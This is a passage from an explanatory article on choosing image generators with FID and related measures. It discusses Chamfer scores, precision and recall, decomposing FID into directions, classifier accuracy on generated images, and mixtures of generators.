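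In the remaining 35 pairs, one generator has better fidelity and the other has better coverage. For example, iMF-M/2 produces images closer to real photographs than four-step IMM does, but IMM covers more of the real data. iMF-M/2 has a slightly lower FID, while IMM has a lower Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features. Neither score shows how much fidelity or coverage a developer would lose by choosing the generator it ranks higher.

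Separate scores for the same quality can also rank generators differently. BigGAN has higher precision than StyleGAN-XL (0.12 against 0.08) but worse Chamfer-Fidelity (81.82 against 76.17), so a developer who wanted the more realistic GAN would still have to decide which measure to rely on.

The Chamfer distances also detect wrong proportions poorly. In another test, Vashist and colleagues used only real ImageNet photographs and changed how often they drew from 100 of the 1,000 classes. The scores in this table use Inception features, and the Chamfer distances are not multiplied by 100.

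| Share of images from the 100 classes | FID | Recall | Chamfer-Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (correct) | 0.76 | 0.711 | 10.09 |
| 20% | 1.32 | 0.714 | 10.10 |
| 50% | 7.72 | 0.712 | 10.26 |
| 90% | 26.64 | 0.740 | 11.14 |

Doubling the share of these classes raised FID by almost three quarters but hardly changed Chamfer-Coverage, and Recall was highest when the proportions were most wrong. If candidates differ mainly in their proportions, as the real-photograph mixtures in the smiling-face experiment did, replacing FID with these scores could lead to a worse choice.

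### Breaking FID into directions

Another approach is to keep FID but find out where the difference comes from. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, start from the rearrangement behind the formula, which moves each point x of the Gaussian fitted to the real features to a point T(x) of the generated one. FID is the average squared length of these moves. The part that belongs to a direction w, a vector of length 1, is

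FD(w) = E[(w·(x − T(x)))²]

For any full set of perpendicular directions, the parts add up exactly to FID. Suppose two uncorrelated features both follow N(0, 1) in the real data. If the generator shifts the mean of one by 0.5 and reduces the standard deviation of the other to 0.8, they contribute 0.25 and 0.04 to an FID of 0.29. The two parts distinguish the shifted mean from the lost variety, which the score alone can't do.

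Lee and Kim applied this to Stable Diffusion 1.5 with COCO as the reference set, which gave an FID of 14.6. They searched for the directions that contributed most to the score, and one accounted for 24% of it. To interpret that direction, they used CLIP to find real images that matched opposite descriptions, such as a single clean subject and a cluttered scene, and compared the images' Inception features. The direction mostly reflected how simple the composition was, and the generated images were simpler than the real ones.

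This helps explain why Lee and Pak found that FID on COCO got worse with more sampling steps, even though the images improved. About two thirds of the increase came from the same direction, because extra steps made the compositions even simpler. A developer who wants clear pictures of single objects might reasonably ignore that part of the score.

The method is a limited guide to choosing a model. The three largest directions account for only 30% of the FID, and the third had no clear match among the 24 concepts that Lee and Kim tried with CLIP. The directions also come from the same means and covariances as FID, so they can't reveal differences that FID misses. Lee and Kim acknowledge that a single number is useful because it makes models easy to compare.

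### Choosing with two scores

The practical objection to using two scores is that a developer has to choose one model, and two scores rank a pair of models only if one is better on both. One model was better on both in 93% of the pairs in the Chamfer comparison, although those generators differed widely in quality. Snapshots of one GAN can be harder to rank. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* found that StyleGAN's snapshots covered a wide range of trade-offs between precision and recall.

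A developer can first discard every snapshot that another one beats on both scores. The snapshots that remain form the Pareto frontier, and choosing between them requires a decision about how much fidelity and coverage matter. One way to express this is the formula that Sajjadi and colleagues use to combine precision p and recall r:

F = (1 + β²)pr / (β²p + r)

A β above 1 gives more weight to recall, and a β below 1 to precision. Suppose model A has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.4, while model B has 0.6 for both.

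| | β = 1/8 | β = 1 | β = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Model A ranks higher if precision matters most, and model B ranks higher otherwise. The result is again a single score, but the developer has chosen the weights. FID also balances fidelity and coverage, but its formula and features determine that balance, which can change with the reference set.

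The weights given to precision and recall can affect the choice between families of models. Sajjadi and colleagues applied their measure to the seven kinds of GAN and the VAE that Lucic and colleagues had compared. In that earlier comparison, the VAE had the worst FID on every dataset. On Fashion-MNIST, Sajjadi and colleagues found that the VAEs generally had lower precision than the GANs, higher recall, or both. Someone who needed broad coverage and could tolerate blurry images might therefore prefer a VAE.

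It is often easier to set a minimum for one score and rank the models by the other. A company that makes stock portraits could require a certain precision and then choose the model with the highest recall among those that meet it. If the models allow truncation, the company should compare them at the settings it plans to use, because a varied GAN that fails the precision requirement at ψ = 1 may pass at ψ = 0.7 and still have the highest recall.

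## What "closest to the data" means when models weight the modes differently

Reasonable definitions of the closest model can disagree even when we know every distribution exactly. Suppose real images fall into three equally common modes, where a single feature equals 0, 1 and 10 respectively. Model A misplaces 10% of its images, putting them at 1 instead of 0. Model B misplaces only 2%, but puts them at 10 instead of 0.

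| | Share at 0 | Share at 1 | Share at 10 | Mean | Standard deviation | Total variation | Population FID | Exact squared 2-Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 3.67 | 4.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model A | 0.233 | 0.433 | 0.333 | 3.77 | 4.42 | 0.10 | 0.015 | 0.10 |
| Model B | 0.313 | 0.333 | 0.353 | 3.87 | 4.55 | 0.02 | 0.043 | 1.64 |

B is closer to the data by total variation, the share of images that would have to change mode, but A is closer by FID, mainly because its mean is off by 0.1 while B's is off by 0.2.

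These are population values, so sampling error can't explain the disagreement. FID's reliance on two moments can't explain it either, because the exact distance also ranks A first, by an even wider margin. Wu explains that with a single feature, the rearrangement with the smallest mean squared distance keeps the values in order. For A, it moves 10% of the images by 1, giving a mean squared distance of 0.10 × 1² = 0.10. For B, it moves 2% from 0 to 1 and another 2% from 1 to 10, giving 0.02 × 1² + 0.02 × 9² = 1.64.

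Total variation also measures how much rearrangement is needed to match the data, but it counts every move between modes equally, however far apart they are. Choosing A is therefore right if putting an image in the wrong mode matters less when the two modes look alike, and wrong if all such mistakes are equally bad.

Under MMD, which model is closer to the data depends on the kernel's bandwidth. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, the squared MMD is about 0.0079 for A and 0.0008 for B, so B is closer. With a bandwidth of 10, the values are about 0.0001 and 0.0003, so A is closer. The narrow kernel treats the three modes as almost equally different, while the wide one reflects the distances between them. Jitkrittum and colleagues warn that the result of a relative MMD test also depends on the kernel.

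Total variation also depends on what we choose to count as a mode. If 0 and 1 count as one mode, A's proportions match the data exactly, and total variation also ranks A first.

This problem doesn't arise in the experiment with smiling and non-smiling faces, because with only two modes, total variation and population FID rank the real-photograph candidates in essentially the same order.

### Which yardstick suits which use

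Suppose the three modes are chest scans, with healthy lungs at 0, early tumours at 1 and scans from a different angle at 10. The first two are close together because an early tumour can look much like healthy tissue. Model A would show tumours in 43% of its scans instead of 33%. That would be a serious fault if a hospital used the scans to estimate how many patients need treatment, so the hospital should prefer B.

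Now suppose the modes are three kinds of background face in a computer game, two of which look almost the same. Players probably won't notice A's mistake but might notice B's. A developer who wants the images to resemble the real ones overall has good reason to prefer A, and FID is a reasonable guide if its features reflect what people see.

Developers who need balanced training data may not want a generator to match the real proportions. If 90% of the real portraits show one group and the developer wants equal numbers from two groups, meeting that goal will worsen the generator's FID. The developer should either count the groups in the generated images or compute FID against a balanced reference set.

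### Classifiers trained on generated images

If the images are for training a classifier, the most direct test is to train one. Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, did this with ImageNet:

1. Replace every training photograph with a generated image of the same class.
2. Train a ResNet-50 classifier on the generated images alone.
3. Measure its accuracy on real validation photographs.

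They compared BigGAN-deep, a GAN, with VQ-VAE-2, a variational autoencoder, and HAM, which builds an image piece by piece. Top-1 accuracy is how often the classifier's first guess is right, and top-5 accuracy is how often the right class is among its first five guesses.

| Training images | Width in pixels | FID | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 256 | 2.47 | 73.09% | 91.47% |
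| BigGAN-deep | 256 | 11.78 | 42.65% | 65.92% |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 256 | 38.05 | 54.83% | 77.59% |
| Real | 128 | 1.61 | 68.82% | 88.79% |
| BigGAN-deep | 128 | 4.22 | 40.64% | 64.44% |
| HAM | 128 | 46.05 | 54.05% | 77.33% |

At both image sizes, training on images from the generator with the much worse FID produced the better classifier. The classifier trained on BigGAN-deep's larger images recognised no balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners or spatulas, while the one trained on VQ-VAE-2's images recognised at least some examples of every class.

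This is strong evidence that FID can pick the wrong generator for training a classifier, but not that it misjudges mode proportions. The first step gives every generator the correct number of images per class, so the differences must come from the images within each class.

Inception features may be partly responsible. Ravuri and Vinyals compressed the real training photographs with VQ-VAE-2 and reconstructed them. The copies looked nearly identical to the originals, but their FID was 8.69, worse than BigGAN-deep's best score of 7.42. A classifier trained on the copies reached 69.90% top-1 accuracy, compared with 39.07% for one trained on the GAN's images.

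FID was more useful for choosing between settings of the same GAN. Ravuri and Vinyals trained classifiers on images from BigGAN-deep at eight levels of truncation, a technique that redraws noise values too far from zero. The setting with the lowest FID gave a top-1 accuracy of 39.07%, not far below the best result of 42.65%, while the worst setting gave 5.11%. The correlation between FID and accuracy was still only 0.16 in size, because the two least truncated settings had higher FIDs but trained the best classifiers.

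The best generator can also depend on how the developer uses the images. When Ravuri and Vinyals added generated images to the real training set instead of replacing it, BigGAN-deep did better than VQ-VAE-2. The most helpful images came from heavily truncated versions of the GAN, whose images vary little, and even these raised top-5 accuracy by only about 0.2%. This is likely because the real photographs already supplied the variety, so the quality of the added images mattered more.

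Results differ across later studies on how well FID predicts how useful a generator's images are for training. *CheXGenBench* (2025) ranked generators of chest X-rays and found that their ranks by FID had a correlation of 0.77 with their ranks by classification performance and 0.78 with their ranks by segmentation (outlining structures in an image). However, several generators with worse FIDs tied for first place in classification.

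The results for other medical images are less favourable to FID. *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance* (2025) found no clear link between performance on retinal images and FID or any of six other metrics. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) cites Pritam and Jain's comparison of StyleGAN2-ADA with a diffusion model on over 14,000 skin images. The generator with the better FID and related scores did not simply produce the better classifier.

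FID also ignores class labels. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) reports that adding one wrong label for every correct one to a diffusion model's training data raised its FID on CIFAR-10 only from 3.49 to 3.62. Classification accuracy fell, mainly because the images no longer matched the classes they were supposed to show. A GAN that generated smiling faces when asked for non-smiling ones, and vice versa, could still have a perfect FID.

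High classifier accuracy doesn't prove that a generator matches the data, either. Ravuri and Vinyals point out that a generator could memorise its training images, or mix good images with noise that looks nothing like them, and its output could still train a good classifier. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 3* (2025) treats FID and classifier accuracy as complementary. FID compares whole distributions, while classifier accuracy is sensitive to outliers and to images near the boundary between classes.

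### When the best choice is a mixture

Using several generators is sometimes better than choosing one. Suppose half the real values are −1 and half are +1, while one generator produces only −1 and another only +1. Each generator has an FID of 2 and a total variation of 0.5. If the developer picks one of the two at random for each sample, both distances fall to 0. The smiling and non-smiling GANs that Jitkrittum and colleagues compared on an even mix of faces resemble these two generators.

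If the second generator supplies a share w of the images, the FID is 2 − 4√(w(1 − w)), so taking only 10% of the images from it reduces the FID from 2 to 0.8.

FID is convex in the mixture weights, so a mixture's FID is never higher than the weighted average of its generators' FIDs. Dibaei Nia and Farnia (2026) prove this in *Mixture-Greedy for Online Generative Model Selection*. Let m and C be the mean and covariance matrix of the real features, and μ and Σ those of the mixture. Let S be the average over the mixture of xx′, the matrix of pairwise products of an image's features x.

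1. Both μ and S are linear in the weights, because each is a weighted average of the generators' own values.
2. The covariance matrix is Σ = S − μμ′, so its trace is Tr(S) − ‖μ‖². The first term of FID, ‖μ − m‖², equals ‖μ‖² − 2m·μ + ‖m‖². When we add the two, ‖μ‖² cancels, which leaves FID = ‖m‖² + Tr(C) − 2m·μ + Tr(S) − 2Tr((C^½ΣC^½)^½). Everything before the last term is linear in the weights, apart from a constant.
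3. The covariance matrix is concave in the weights. If we blend two mixtures in shares t and 1 − t, the result has the weighted average of their covariance matrices plus t(1 − t)dd′, where d is the difference between their means. This extra variation can't be negative in any direction.
4. The trace of a matrix square root is increasing and concave. Multiplying Σ by C^½ on both sides preserves the inequality from the third step, so the trace in the last term is at least the weighted average of its values for the two mixtures.
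5. FID subtracts twice that trace from a linear quantity, so the blend's FID is at most the weighted average of the two FIDs.

A mixture doesn't always beat the best generator. An equal mixture of generators with FIDs of 10 and 12 can't score above 11, but it could still score above 10.

The proof also makes it practical to search for the best weights. Once a developer has estimated each generator's mean and its average of xx′, they can use the formula to calculate the FID of any mixture without generating more images. Because FID is convex in the weights, gradient descent can't get stuck at weights that are only locally best.

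Rezaei, Farnia and Li (2024), in *Be More Diverse Than the Most Diverse*, tested mixtures of real generators, as did Dibaei Nia and Farnia. Both papers used DINOv2 features, so the scores below are not comparable with ordinary FIDs, even though the 2024 paper labels them FID. The proof applies to any set of features.

| Experiment | Dataset | Best single generator | Its Fréchet distance | Mixture's Fréchet distance |
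|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaei and colleagues | FFHQ | StyleNAT | 185.07 | 170.11 |
| Rezaei and colleagues | LSUN-Bedroom | iDDPM | 154.68 | 149.78 |
| Dibaei Nia and Farnia | FFHQ | StyleGAN-XL | 164.13 | 155.13 |

On FFHQ, both papers used the same five generators but found different winners. In the 2024 results, StyleNAT was ahead of StyleGAN-XL by only 1.1, and each score had a standard deviation of more than 2, so the choice between them hardly mattered. Mixing generators improved the score by about 15. The mixture took 8% of its images from InsGen, which a developer looking for a single winner would have discarded because its own distance was 278.24.

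The bedroom mixture took about half its images from StyleGAN and half from iDDPM, a diffusion model. The improvement was smaller, at 4.9, with standard deviations of 2.2 for the mixture and 3.0 for iDDPM.

Mixtures improve the score by adding variety. Rezaei and colleagues explain that the average quality of a mixture's images can't exceed that of its best generator. When they chose the FFHQ weights to minimise a kernel distance, the mixture's recall was 0.57, compared with 0.515 for the best single generator. But its density, which measures fidelity, was 0.816, compared with 0.959 for the best single generator. A developer who needs every portrait to look convincing might still prefer a single generator.

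FID can also exaggerate how well a mixture fits. If the real values follow N(0, 1), an equal mixture of the generators at −1 and +1 has an FID of 0, even though its exact squared distance from the real distribution is about 0.40. The mixture is still an improvement, because the exact squared distance for either generator alone is 2.

Mixtures can also have an advantage under measures other than FID. Squared MMD, and therefore KID, is convex too, because it is a quadratic function of the weights that never curves downwards. Total variation is also convex. Developers who switch to one of these measures may still find that no single generator is the best choice.

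Using several generators has practical drawbacks, and it doesn't help someone who needs one network to edit or train further. Rezaei and colleagues therefore also describe a method that adds a penalty for each generator still in use and drops those whose benefit is smaller than the penalty.

### How to settle a disagreement

Estimating FID more precisely won't settle a disagreement between two developers about models A and B in the three-point example. They should agree on a criterion before they see any scores. For example, they might rule out any model that gets an age group's share wrong by more than two percentage points, then choose the one with the best image quality from those that remain.

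They can then test the proposed metric on candidates made by mixing held-out real photographs in known proportions. The test should use the same number of images as the final evaluation and at least three modes. Some candidates should have the wrong balance between two similar modes, and others between two very different ones. If the metric ranks these candidates differently from the agreed yardstick, the developers shouldn't use it to choose a generator.

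If proportions matter, the simplest check is to count the images in each mode. Either people or a classifier can label them, but a classifier's mistakes can distort the count. Suppose it recognises a fraction a of smiling faces and wrongly labels a fraction b of the others as smiling. If it reports a share q of smiling faces, the corrected share is

p = (q − b) / (a − b)

With a = 0.95 and b = 0.10, a reported share of 52.5% corresponds to a true share of 50%. The developer should measure a and b on a hand-labelled sample from each generator, because the classifier may make different mistakes on generated faces than on real ones.

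Counting also needs far fewer images than FID to detect small errors in proportions. Suppose the target is 50% smiling faces, and two models produce 51% and 52%. With accurate labels, about 13,500 random images from each model are enough to identify the closer model in 95% of trials. FID would need roughly 250,000, by the earlier estimate for the face experiment.

Counting the images in each mode doesn't measure their quality, so a developer has to check that separately. Jitkrittum and colleagues checked both counts and quality for a GAN trained on MNIST, comparing snapshots after 15 and 17 passes through the training data. They first confirmed that both snapshots produced the ten digits in roughly equal numbers. They then compared the snapshots near real examples of each digit, using 2,000 images from each snapshot and repeating the comparison 200 times. The later snapshot was better at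 sixes but worse at threes and nines, with no clear difference for the other digits.
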